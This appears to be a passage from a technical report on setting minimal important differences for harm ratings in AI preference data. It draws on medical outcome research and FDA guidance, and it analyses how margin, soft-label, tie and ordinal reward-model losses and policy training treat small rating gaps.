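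More recent results are mixed, even within one study. In *Validity, reliability, responsiveness, and clinically meaningful change threshold estimates*, Clarke, Wong and colleagues (2024) analysed a breast cancer questionnaire that 101 patients completed during a drug trial. On its 32-point scale of physical symptoms, the threshold for a change in a group's average was 2 points for improvement and 3 for worsening. For a change in one patient, it was 6 points for improvement and 4 for worsening. Few patients improved, so the figures for improvement are especially uncertain.

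Panel members might judge the same difference of 0.8 in harm ratings differently depending on whether they are asked if response B is meaningfully worse than response A or if A is meaningfully better than B. The team could give each wording to half of the panel and compare the results.

The direction of a difference matters more when a developer compares a new model with the one already in use. A developer who copied the cancer and SF-36 results would tolerate a deterioration larger than the smallest improvement worth having. That would be a strange policy for safety, and the medical evidence doesn't support it, because it describes what patients noticed and reported, not how much deterioration anyone should accept.

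The choice of judge and question can change the MID too. In a rheumatoid arthritis trial, researchers used five anchors for the SF-36 and got different MIDs. De Vet and colleagues explain how this can happen with an anchor about overall health. If people with asthma care much more about breathlessness than about their mood, a small change in breathlessness will affect their overall rating, but their mood will have to change a lot to affect it. Similarly, a panel asked about the overall harm of medical advice might ignore half a step on a scale of insulting language, but consider it important if asked about insults.

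The definition of "important" may affect the threshold most. The medical MIDs of about one SEM mentioned earlier were mostly for slight improvement, and those of about 2.5 SEMs were for moderate or great improvement. As an illustration, with five raters per response and the invented rater error, those multiples would give thresholds of 0.38 and 0.95. The gap between Responses A and B exceeds the first threshold but not the second.

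Users, members of a targeted group and lawyers may have good reasons to disagree about how large a difference in harm matters, and raters from different groups also use harm scales differently. Reporting a separate minimal important difference (MID) for each panel, rather than choosing one judge and one question, keeps that disagreement visible.

### Why regulators moved towards ranges

By 2006, several medical researchers were recommending a range of MIDs with reasonable bounds instead of one fixed value. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar position in *Patient-Focused Drug Development*, an April 2023 draft guidance for companies that use questionnaires and similar measures in clinical trials.

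The FDA calls a difference between two scores a "meaningful score difference" if patients would regard it as meaningful. It asks companies to choose a range that reflects most patients, because any single threshold will be wrong for some of them. The range should be wider if the anchor is only weakly related to the scores, or if different anchors, studies or groups of patients give different results. The FDA also tells companies to check whether the threshold is the same at every starting score and in both directions, and allows them to use different thresholds if it isn't.

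One of its hypothetical examples is a treatment that improves scores on a 20-point scale of daily functioning, where the threshold for a meaningful improvement is somewhere between 3 and 5 points. If the entire 95% confidence interval for the average effect is above 5 points, most patients would probably consider that effect meaningful. A company still has to choose a single threshold if it wants to count the patients who improved by a meaningful amount.

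Suppose that two panels give MIDs of 0.6 and 1.0 for the harm scale. The gap of 0.8 between Responses A and B is important under the first MID but not the second. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, based on the five raters' paired grades, runs from about −0.6 to 2.2. Because this interval includes zero and both MIDs, we could not tell whether the gap is important even if the panels agreed on one of them.

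The draft also describes "meaningful score regions", ranges of scores that correspond to recognisably different experiences, such as no, mild, moderate or severe impairment. Companies can find the boundaries with an anchor or by "bookmarking", in which patients, carers or clinicians sort descriptions of patients' experiences into ordered categories. A harm panel could sort responses similarly, for example by whether an injured person could recover without help. A difference in ratings would then count as meaningful if it crossed a boundary between regions.

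Regions could capture the legal line in the debt example better than a fixed difference. But they have the same weakness as a written policy, because the boundary matters rather than the size of the difference.

At an FDA workshop in September 2025, an agency statistician gave a hypothetical example of how to use the regions. The slides, published as *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), present a 24-point symptom index and two possible results from patient interviews. In one, patients value having no symptoms or only mild ones. In the other, they value improving by at least one region, such as from severe to moderate. A patient who improved from severe to moderate would count as a success only in the second case. For AI responses, the first approach suits an absolute limit on harm, and the second suits comparisons between responses. The slides don't present either regions or differences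 as better in general, and they reject distribution-based methods as the primary evidence for either.

Craven (2023) reports in *Stakeholders want consistency, more examples in last FDA draft guidance* that AstraZeneca asked the FDA to avoid both new terms and use names that make clear how each threshold applies. The industry group PhRMA wanted the agency to build on existing methods instead of introducing new ones. These objections are mostly about wording, and neither AstraZeneca nor PhRMA seems to have argued for returning to a single number.

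The guidance was apparently still a draft as of early December 2026. In a presentation on 16 April 2026, FDA (2026) listed only the April 2023 version, although the agency had finalised the previous guidance in the series in October 2025.

### What to do with each pair

A developer has to decide how to handle every pair in the training data, including those that fall inside the range. The sensible way to handle a pair depends on whether the gap is detectable and whether it reaches the MID.

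| | Gap reaches the MID | Gap is below the MID |
|---|---|---|
| **Detectable** | Use the label | Record the difference, but give it no weight |
| **Not detectable** | Collect more ratings | Treat the pair as a near tie |

In the invented example, the MID is 0.8, and the smallest detectable difference with five independent raters per response is 1.05. A gap of 1.6 is both detectable and important, so the developer can use the label. The gap of 0.8 between A and B reaches the MID but could be noise, so the developer needs ratings from at least four more people per response. The developer should set the final number of raters in advance, because stopping as soon as a gap passes the test would produce more false positives. More ratings will not resolve consistent disagreements like those between the three psychiatrists.

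A gap of 0.2 from five raters is neither detectable nor important by these standards, and treating the pair as a near tie is a sensible default. But the 95% interval for the real gap runs from −0.85 to 1.25, so the real gap could still be important. For prompts about suicide or weapons, the developer might therefore pay for more ratings. A grade of 4 from a single rater is also worth checking, whatever the average.

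The remaining combination, a real difference too small to matter, is harder to establish than it appears in the table. With 20 raters per response, a developer can detect a gap of 0.6, but the 95% interval for that gap extends to 1.13, well above the MID of 0.8. For the interval to exclude both zero and 0.8, the smallest detectable difference has to be below 0.4, which requires at least 35 raters per response. Few developers will ever have that many raters for one pair, and repeated grades from one language model can't replace them.

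If the MID is a range, the developer must also choose which end to use. The FDA asks companies to balance the risk of dismissing a meaningful difference against the risk of counting a trivial one, and the right balance depends on the use. The lower end is easier to defend for severe harm, where overlooking a real difference is the more serious mistake. The upper end might suit minor faults, where acting on trivial differences could make answers less useful for little benefit.

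### When small differences add up

A strong objection to ignoring small differences is that a difference too small to matter in one pair can matter across a population. Suppose that two models each write ten million responses, with average harm ratings of 0.20 and 0.24. The gap of 0.04 is one-twentieth of the MID, but it could arise in very different ways:

| Change from the first model to the second | Responses affected | Share with a gap of at least 0.8 |
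|---|---|---|
| Every response is 0.04 more harmful | 10,000,000 | 0% |
| 4% of responses move from 0 to 1 | 400,000 | 4% |
| 2% of responses move from 0 to 2 | 200,000 | 2% |
| 1% of responses move from 0 to 4 | 100,000 | 1% |

In the last case, the second model produces 100,000 more extremely harmful responses. An MID of 0.8 for one pair has no bearing on whether that increase is acceptable.

Medical researchers set separate thresholds for individuals and groups. For improvement in physical symptoms, Clarke and colleagues estimated a threshold of 2 points for a change in a group's average, 2 points for a difference between two treatment groups, and 6 points for a change in a single patient. A group's average can improve by 2 points when some patients improve a great deal and most hardly change. AstraZeneca distinguished the same three thresholds in its comments on the draft guidance and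 asked the FDA to acknowledge that they could differ and might need different methods.

The difference between 2 and 6 points doesn't show how far apart group and individual thresholds for harm ratings should be. The group estimates for improvement used patients' reports of pain as the anchor, while the individual estimate used their ability to do usual activities. Clarke and colleagues also wanted individual thresholds to exceed measurement error, which was as high as 3.8 points. Error matters less for a group because much of it averages out. For worsening on the questionnaire's total score, the group and individual thresholds were both 7 points. None of these thresholds was strictly minimal, because the researchers had combined patients who reported minimal changes with those who reported moderate ones.

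A group threshold on average harm would still miss the problem in the table, because all four rows have the same average. The FDA workshop slides similarly note that a treatment can produce the same kind of difference in averages by helping everyone a little or by helping only some patients. The FDA also warns that when a scale combines outcomes as different as symptoms and death, an average can show an overall benefit while hiding serious harm.

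An average harm rating can fall while extreme harm increases. If 5% of responses moved from a rating of 1 to 0 and another 1% moved from 0 to 4, the average would fall by 0.01. The new model would look slightly safer, even though it would produce 100,000 more extreme responses in every ten million.

Developers can avoid this by comparing how often each model's responses receive each grade, with a separate limit for the most severe. They can also give both models the same prompts and count how often the new model's response is worse by at least the MID, as in the last column of the table. Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If 1% of responses are extremely harmful, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 responses. A model with that rate would still produce about 1,000 extremely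 harmful responses in ten million.

The objection also applies to training pairs, because a reward model can turn a small difference into a repeated behavior. Suppose 500 pairs of answers about medicines differ mainly in whether they mention a drug interaction, and leaving it out raises the harm rating by an average of 0.2. Few of these pairs would show a detectable or important gap on their own. But if the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% interval for their average is 0.12 to 0.28, so the omission is more harmful on average. A model that learned to leave out the interaction could do so in millions of conversations.

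Averaging over the 500 pairs removes most of the random error but leaves the effect of the omission, so it is worth keeping the original ratings even for pairs that count as near ties or receive no weight. The developer can later group the pairs by topic or by a feature such as a missing warning, and look for small differences in a consistent direction. Averaging would also leave any bias that all the raters share, so someone else, in this case a pharmacist, needs to check a consistent difference before the developer trains on it.

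## Turning severity differences into reward margins

A developer who has decided which differences in harm ratings matter still has to build that decision into the reward model's training loss. The plain Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on the size of the rating difference, but several other losses do. In the formulas below, d is the safer response's reward minus the more harmful response's reward. If a label favours the more harmful response, its loss uses −d instead.

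### Margins, weights and soft labels

For Llama 2, its 2023 language model, Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward difference:

Margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a pair whose rewards differ by 3 has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal rewards and no margin. The rewards have to differ by 6 before the loss falls to 0.05. Training can still leave a pair's difference below the margin, with a higher loss, so the margin is not a strict minimum.

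If each response has its own rating, the margin can be the difference between the two, as Lambert explains. Responses A and B would then have a margin of 0.8. Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the preference strength outside the logarithm, where it acts as a weight:

Scaled loss = −m log σ(d)

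A "much better" label has a weight of 3 and a "slightly better" label has a weight of 1, so the stronger pair counts as if it appeared in the data three times. The loss does not specify how far apart the rewards should be.

Soft labels turn the strength into a probability q that the chosen response really is better:

Soft-label loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible labels for the four strengths. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, where d is the reward gap and q is the label, so these labels correspond to reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

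Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same data, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored the resulting models on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons between a better and a worse response. They trained some models from scratch and started others from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | Overall, from scratch | Safety, from scratch | Overall, after rating training | Safety, after rating training |
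|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 | 94.3 |

When the reward model was trained from scratch, adding the margin raised the safety score by 4.1 points but lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8, so the overall score did not change. When the model was first trained on ratings, the margin raised the safety score by only 0.3 points. RewardBench's safety questions mostly contrast refusing an unsafe request with complying, which is a large difference in harm, so they are a weak test of whether a margin helps with small differences.

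Wang and colleagues had also filtered the training labels heavily. Three to five annotators compared most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements, then removed the 10% of pairs with the widest remaining disagreement and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from a weighted kappa of 0.49 to 0.88, but some increase was inevitable after they removed conflicting judgements.

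### What a margin does to the reward gap

Suppose that 75% of judges prefer the safer response and that each judgement becomes a separate training label. The average plain loss is:

L(d) = −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d)

The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap d is −0.75 σ(−d) + 0.25 σ(d), which simplifies to σ(d) − 0.75. The loss is lowest where this slope is zero, at σ(d) = 0.75, which gives a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

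Now suppose that every label has a margin of 1, whichever response it favours:

L(d) = −0.75 log σ(d − 1) − 0.25 log σ(−d − 1)

The slope is zero when 0.75 σ(1 − d) = 0.25 σ(1 + d). Writing x for e^d turns this into a quadratic equation:

x² − 2ex − 3 = 0, so x = e + √(e² + 3) ≈ 5.94 and d = ln x ≈ 1.78

Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.78 would mean that 86% of judges preferred the safer response. The judges' opinions are the same as before, but the reward model now overstates their agreement. The same calculation gives the resting point for other majorities and margins:

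| Judges who prefer the safer response | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 2 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 1.55 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.71 | 3.70 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 4.89 | 5.89 |

A margin leaves the reward gap at zero when judges are evenly split, but it greatly widens the gap when there is a slight majority. With a margin of 3, a 55% majority produces a larger reward gap than a 75% majority does without one. This could happen with the three psychiatrists described earlier. If each side of a divided panel calls its favourite "significantly better", the margin makes the reward gap look like the result of broad agreement.

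The scaled loss, by contrast, leaves the gap at 1.10 if every label on a pair has the same weight, because the weight cancels out. A larger weight still gives the pair more influence on the model than other pairs have. The gap changes only if the two sides' preferences differ in strength, so that their labels have different weights. If the majority's labels have a weight of 3 and the minority's have a weight of 1, the majority's share of the total weight rises from 75% to 90%, and the gap rises to 2.20.

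Soft labels can count the same uncertainty twice. If the developer gives each judge's label a q of 0.75 and 75% of judges favour the safer response, the average target is only 0.625 and the gap converges to 0.51. A better method is to use one soft label per pair, equal to the share of judges who chose the safer response. This produces the same gap as training on each judge's choice as a separate comparison.

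All these figures are for one pair fitted alone. In a real reward model, a pair's gap also depends on what the model learns from similar pairs.

### Ties and learned thresholds

The margin loss inflates the gap because its two probabilities do not add up to 1. With a margin of 1 and a reward gap of 1.10, σ(d − 1) is 0.52 and σ(−d − 1) is 0.11, which leaves 37% unassigned. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, used a model from the 1960s that assigns the remainder to ties:

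P(safer response preferred) = σ(d − α)

P(more harmful response preferred) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

The larger α is, the more often judges declare a tie. For a pair with a clear winner, the loss equals a margin loss with m = α. For a tied pair, the loss is lowest at d = 0, so training pulls the two rewards together. A developer who puts the same margin on every pair and discards the ties is therefore fitting a tie model to data that contains no ties, and training widens the reward gaps to make ties less likely under the model.

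Guo and colleagues tested the idea in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They built datasets of 20,000 pairs, up to 30% of which were ties because GPT-4 had given both responses the same quality score. Ordinary DPO had to treat one response in each tied pair as the winner. When ties made up 20% of the data, its accuracy on untied test pairs fell from 76.4% to 75.0%, while the accuracy of a version that models ties fell from 77.2% to 76.4%. On a dataset of human votes with 17% ties, ordinary DPO fell from 77.5% to 76.3%, but the tie-aware version rose from 76.8% to 78.5%. With ties included, the tie-aware version was more accurate than ordinary DPO on both datasets, but including ties improved its accuracy only on the human votes.

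An ordinal model extends this approach to several degrees of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues used labels from −3 to 3, with a threshold for each step away from zero. For labels that favour the safer response, the model is:

P(label is k or higher) = σ(d − t_k), with t₁ < t₂ < t₃

The probability of a particular label is the difference between the cumulative probabilities at neighbouring thresholds. With invented thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a reward gap of 2 gives a 20% chance of "slightly better", 35% of "better" and 27% of "much better". The remaining 18% covers ties and judgements in the other direction, which have their own thresholds at −0.5, −1.5 and −3. The loss is the negative log probability of the annotator's label. Training on this loss pushes the reward gap above a high threshold for a strong label and between two lower thresholds for a weak one.

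The researchers also tried an all-threshold loss, which adds up a separate penalty for each threshold, so a prediction on the wrong side of several thresholds is penalized more than a prediction on the wrong side of one. In both versions, the model learns the thresholds together with the rewards, so nobody has to decide in advance that "much better" is worth 3.

This freedom means that if every training pair already falls between the right thresholds, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore added a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without it, the thresholds grew throughout training. With λ = 1, they settled within the first 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, they took longer and moved in sudden jumps. The rewards became unreliable during these jumps, so the researchers did not evaluate models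 saved then. The thresholds closest to zero settled soonest. Because λ affects the size of the thresholds, a developer cannot reuse a threshold from one training run in another.

### How the ordinal losses performed

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose labels grade overall quality rather than harm. They evaluated the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests subtler differences between responses. The most successful ordinal version used the probability-based loss with symmetrical thresholds, so that preferring A to B by two levels mirrored preferring B to A by two levels. It beat the version with asymmetrical thresholds in ten of the twelve comparisons. The table compares the symmetrical version with the Llama 2 margin.

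| Base model and training data | RewardBench, margin | RewardBench, ordinal | RM-Bench, margin | RM-Bench, ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 0.802 | 0.843 | 0.657 | 0.651 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 0.749 | 0.779 | 0.607 | 0.647 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.625 | 0.637 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.650 | 0.676 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
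| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 0.707 | 0.764 | 0.609 | 0.615 |

The ordinal model scored higher than the margin loss in nine of the twelve comparisons, lower in two, and the same in one. Among all six losses in the study, the symmetrical ordinal model scored highest in seven comparisons, the scaled loss in two, and the margin, soft-label and all-threshold losses in one each.

On safety questions alone, the margin beat the ordinal model in four of the twelve comparisons. The largest difference was for Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2, which scored 0.857 on RewardBench's safety questions with the margin and 0.761 with the ordinal loss. The researchers used only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The results favour learned thresholds on average, but a developer who cares mainly about safety should test both.

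On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs in the wrong order, with an average reward gap of 3.827 between the two responses. The ordinal model misranked 282 pairs, with an average gap of 0.501. Its largest gap on a misranked pair was about 2.5, compared with about 20 for the plain model. The researchers conclude that the ordinal model makes its mistakes on ambiguous cases and with little confidence.

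The ordinal model clearly makes fewer errors, but the drop in their average size is hard to interpret because both averages are in raw reward units and the penalty on the thresholds also limits how large the ordinal model's rewards can get. Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by eight would reduce its average error to about 0.48 without correcting any mistakes. A fairer comparison would divide each model's wrong reward gaps by the typical size of its correct ones.

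An ordinal model can also predict the strength of a preference. On HelpSteer3 validation data, it predicted the exact label about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label for 29.7% of 448 test pairs and came within one level for 72.5%, compared with 60.2% and 95.7% of the training pairs. A one-level difference in strength is evidently hard to predict for responses the model hasn't seen.

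The researchers then tested whether training with a simpler loss and fitting thresholds afterwards would give the same result. The margin model with added thresholds predicted the exact label for 16.1% of the test pairs and came within one level for 48.7%. Part of the shortfall may come from fitting the thresholds to the training pairs, for which a reward model tends to produce larger gaps than for new pairs. Thresholds fitted to held-out pairs might do better.

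### What the noise tests can establish

Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the training labels to test how label errors affected the ordinal model. When they replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, the RewardBench average fell from 0.843 to 0.804. It fell to 0.757 when half were random and to 0.532, close to chance, when all were. But when they moved every label by one level, the average was 0.846, slightly higher than with the original labels.

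The researchers call the corruption in the last result systematic, but their formula moves each label up or down at random with equal probability, so the movements largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. Even if every label had moved one level in the same direction, the thresholds could have moved with them, and the order of the labels would have contained the same information. The result therefore doesn't show that one-level differences are reliable enough to learn from, or that errors of one level don't matter.

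The corruption also never reverses a preference. A label of 1 becomes 0 or 2, so the pair becomes a tie or a stronger preference for the same response. Errors in harm ratings are more damaging because they affect each response separately. If two responses are one step apart and each rating moves up or down by one step at random, the gap stays at 1 half the time, becomes 3 a quarter of the time, and becomes −1 a quarter of the time, reversing the preference.

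To test whether one-step differences carry information, a developer could reverse a random half of the one-step labels, leave the stronger labels unchanged, and retrain the reward model. If accuracy on new pairs hardly falls, the original one-step labels were contributing little.

### The MID in reward units

A threshold on the rating scale cannot go directly into a reward model, because rewards have their own units. The panel study described earlier provides a way to convert it. The developer scores the panel's pairs with the trained reward model, then fits the logistic curve to the reward gap d instead of the rating gap. With invented coefficients, the result might be:

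ln [π(d) / (1 − π(d))] = −1.5 + 1.2d

Half of the judgements are "enough to matter" at d = 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, so the MID is 1.25 reward units. The reward model should not be trained on the panel's pairs, because training on them would make their gaps unusually large.

At a reward gap of 1.25, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 78% of judges would prefer the safer response, while only 50% consider the difference important. Preference and importance are separate quantities. Nearly everyone might prefer the politer of two harmless answers, which would produce a large reward gap for a difference no one considers important. If many pairs are like that, the curve will be shallow, and the developer should not report an MID in reward units.

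The ordinal model can learn the conversion during training, along with the rewards. If its labels are the panel's four options, the threshold between "not enough to matter" and "just enough to matter" is the MID in reward units. At that reward gap, half of the judges would choose one of the two stronger options.

A simpler conversion multiplies the rating gap by a constant. If reward gaps averaged 1.5 units per rating step, the MID of 0.8 would become 1.2, which is close to 1.25. But this method gives all pairs with the same rating gap the same reward gap. Both pairs in the earlier debt example had a rating gap of 0.5, so both would get a reward gap of 0.75, although the panel considered the difference important in 32% of judgements about ordinary pairs and 62% of judgements about pairs that crossed the legal line. On the curve above, those percentages correspond to reward gaps of about 0.63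 and 1.67. A reward model can make that distinction if it has learned to recognise illegal advice.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests how well a constant might work on average. Its annotators rated the helpfulness of each response and also compared the two directly. The difference in ratings correlated strongly with the strength of the preference (0.90), and 93.4% of the strongest preferences came with a rating difference of 3 or 4 points. Small differences matched preferences less closely. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that preferences derived from rating differences trained weaker Bradley-Terry models than direct comparisons did. A developer with only harm ratings would have to rely on the same kind of conversion.

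The converted MID is safer to use for interpreting reward gaps, or as a threshold inside an ordinal model, than as a training margin, because adding a margin changes the reward scale. For the pair on which 75% of judges prefer the safer response, the reward gap without a margin is 1.10, below the MID of 1.25. Training with a margin of 1.25 raises the gap to 2.00, well above the MID, even though the judges' preferences are the same. The developer would therefore have to estimate the MID again after training.

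*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids the conversion altogether. Its reward model predicts a probability for every possible rating of a response, and the preference probability follows from the two sets of predictions:

P(X rated above Y) = Σ_s P(X = s) × P(Y < s)

If a model of this kind predicted the five raters' grades for Responses A and B, there would be a 68% chance that B's grade was higher, a 20% chance of equal grades, and a 12% chance that A's was higher. The chance that B was at least two steps worse would be 24%. These figures treat the two grades as independent, although the same five people gave both.

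The same model can learn from coarse labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which tie its ratings to absolute quality. The labels changed its average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than one point. Their main benefit for harm ratings would be to give the scale a fixed meaning.

### Margins without human judgements

Asking people how large each difference is costs money, so some researchers derive the margin from a model. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGEND*, did this for safety. They collected harmful and harmless responses to the same harmful questions and recorded how a language model represented each one internally, as a long list of numbers. The average difference between the harmless and harmful representations gave them a direction v that stands for safety. The margin for a new pair is how far apart its two responses are along that direction:

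μ = (h_safer − h_harmful) · v

Here h is the model's internal representation of a response. The researchers sorted these values into ten bins, each holding the same number of values, and gave the bins margins from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Training with margins raised accuracy at picking the safer response by an average of 2.05 percentage points on one safety dataset and 2.34 on another, across four reward models. The gains for individual models ranged from 0.17 to 5.39 points. Labelling took 21 to 23 minutes per dataset. Another method, which averages the reward gaps of three specially trained reward models, produced similar gains but took 72 to 276 minutes.

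Sorting the margins into bins improved accuracy by at least 1.42 points over using the raw values. The smallest model did better with three bins, while the largest benefited from ten. Feng and colleagues explain that the raw values are noisy, so small differences between similar margins can mislead the reward model. This supports the argument that a reward model should not learn from every small numerical difference, but binning reduces noise without identifying which differences are important.

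Equally full bins also make a pair's margin depend on the other pairs in the dataset. The 10% of pairs with the largest differences always get a margin of 1, whether they contrast a rude answer with a polite one or bomb-making instructions with a refusal. The half-standard-deviation rule has the same weakness. Accuracy also depends on the labelling model. When the researchers switched to a larger one, the two smallest reward models were less accurate than they had been without margins.

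Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, let the margin change as the reward model trains. Their reward model keeps its ability to generate text, and the margin depends on how likely it finds each response:

M = −log P(rejected response) + log P(chosen response)

A large M means the model would be much more likely to write the chosen response itself, which the researchers treat as confidence in the label. On role-playing conversations, their full method improved preference ranking by 13% over plain Bradley-Terry. The method also added new training data, so the margin may account for only part of the gain.

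Likelihood seems a poor guide to harm. A language model may assign a higher probability to a fluent, dangerous answer than to an awkward refusal, which would make the margin negative for a pair whose difference in harm is extremely important. As written, the formula also adds a term for every word or word fragment, so a long rejected response tends to increase the margin whatever it contains.

### Filtering by reward difference

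A developer could instead remove pairs whose two responses score too close together. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an initial reward model on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset and used it to calculate the reward gap for every training pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps.

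As a check on whether small gaps meant doubtful labels, GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the original label less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest.

The best results came from keeping 40% to 60% of the data, depending on the base model. Language models trained with the filtered reward models produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen response in 70%, 90% and 75% of cases, compared with 65%, 80% and 64% when the reward models used the full dataset. Performance generally fell when the filter removed more than about half of the pairs. The researchers think the remaining preferences were too simple.

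However, the filtered reward models were hardly any more accurate at ordering test pairs, even though their reward gaps implied higher accuracy. The filter therefore mainly made the reward models more confident, and that change may explain the effects on trained language models.

Lin and colleagues also argue theoretically that using a single label instead of unlimited labels is likely to cause less error in the loss for pairs with larger and more consistent gaps. Their final formula multiplies two averages, one based on the preference probability p and one based on the reward gap d, as though p and d were unrelated. But the method uses d to estimate p. Without averaging the two separately, the squared error for one pair is (1 − p)²d². If p = σ(d), this is zero when the gap is zero, rises until the gap reaches about 1.28, and then falls. This supports keeping pairs with very large gaps, but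 it doesn't show that pairs with the smallest gaps do the most damage.

The gaps may also be unreliable because the initial reward model learned from the same labels it later helped to filter. It may have memorised some mistaken labels and given them large gaps. It may also give small gaps to whole types of harm that it has learned poorly, and the filter would then remove the examples a better model could learn from.

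### Dropping small differences or keeping them

Filtering by harm ratings doesn't require an initial reward model, but the rating gaps also contain errors. Suppose a developer drops every pair with a gap below the MID of 0.8, and five raters grade each response with the same hypothetical rater error as before. The measured gaps average zero, because either response may be the worse one, and have a standard deviation of 0.9.

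The filter would remove 63% of the pairs. It would lose 28% of the pairs whose real gap is at least 0.8, because rater error made those gaps look smaller. Rater error would also inflate some smaller gaps, so about half of the pairs kept would have a real gap below 0.8. Their measured gaps would average 1.29 across all the kept pairs, but their real gaps would average 0.83, so using the measured gaps as margins would make the margins about 55% too large on average.

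The discarded pairs would also contain useful information. About 70% of them would identify the more harmful response correctly. That is too unreliable for a hard label, but a soft label can express it. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the response with the higher rating really is more harmful is 62% for a measured gap of 0.2, 77% for a gap of 0.5 and 88% for a gap of 0.8. (The earlier figure for a gap of 0.8 was 91%, because it assumed a wider spread of real gaps.)

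The 500 pairs about drug interactions from the previous section, with their average gap of 0.2, show how these choices can affect what a reward model learns. The table gives the reward gap that would result if all the reward model learned from these pairs was the value of mentioning the interaction.

| Treatment of gaps below 0.8 | Pairs used | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as ordinary labels | 500 | 0.36 |
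| Drop | 193 | 0.64 |
| Keep as ties | 500 | 0.39 |
| Use soft labels for all pairs | 500 | 0.29 |

With perfect ratings and ordinary labels, the reward gap would be 0.44. Dropping the pairs with small differences exaggerates this small average effect rather than removing it, because 126 of the 193 remaining pairs favour mentioning the interaction and only 67 favour leaving it out. Keeping the other 307 pairs as ties trains the model to reflect that the omission usually makes little difference, and brings the gap back to 0.39. Soft labels understate the effect slightly, because each one allows for error in its own pair without using the pattern across all 500.

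Labeling pairs as ties is therefore a better default than dropping them when the developer wants the size of the reward gap to be meaningful. However, a tie label pulls the two rewards together even if raters missed an important difference. For severe harms, a soft label is more cautious because it keeps a weak preference for the response that is probably safer. Dropping a pair makes most sense when there is reason to think its label is wrong rather than weak, for example if the raters misunderstood the prompt.

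An ordinal model trained on the panel's options would make some of these choices unnecessary, because "more harmful, but not enough to matter" would be its own label. This would require direct comparisons, which cost more than reusing existing harm ratings. A reasonable compromise is to collect comparisons for a few hundred pairs, hold out half, and use that half to test how well models trained with each loss predict which differences the panel considers important.

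## What policy training does with small reward differences

Policy training can still act on reward differences too small to matter, even when the reward model was trained with a careful margin. Two answers that a panel would call equally harmful might receive rewards of 0.50 and 0.54, and the language model can learn from that difference. An ordinal reward model may have learned a threshold for how large a difference must be to matter, but that threshold is part of its loss, and policy training normally uses only the reward.

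### From a small gap to a strong preference

The usual penalty for departing from the starting model is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Lambert derives the policy that best balances the expected reward against this penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model writes response y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

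New odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of A over B by e³, or about 20. If the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, the optimal policy would write A about 95% of the time. Yet 0.3 is less than a quarter of the invented MID of 1.25 reward units from the previous section. If every response with some trivial feature received an extra 0.3, and 5% of the starting model's responses had that feature, about 51% of the optimal policy's responses would have it.

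Policy training amplifies slight majorities among judges in the same way. If 55% of judges prefer the safer response, the reward gap is 0.20, and the optimal policy would choose that response 88% of the time. Adding a margin of 1 to the reward model's loss would make the problem worse, raising the figure to 98%.

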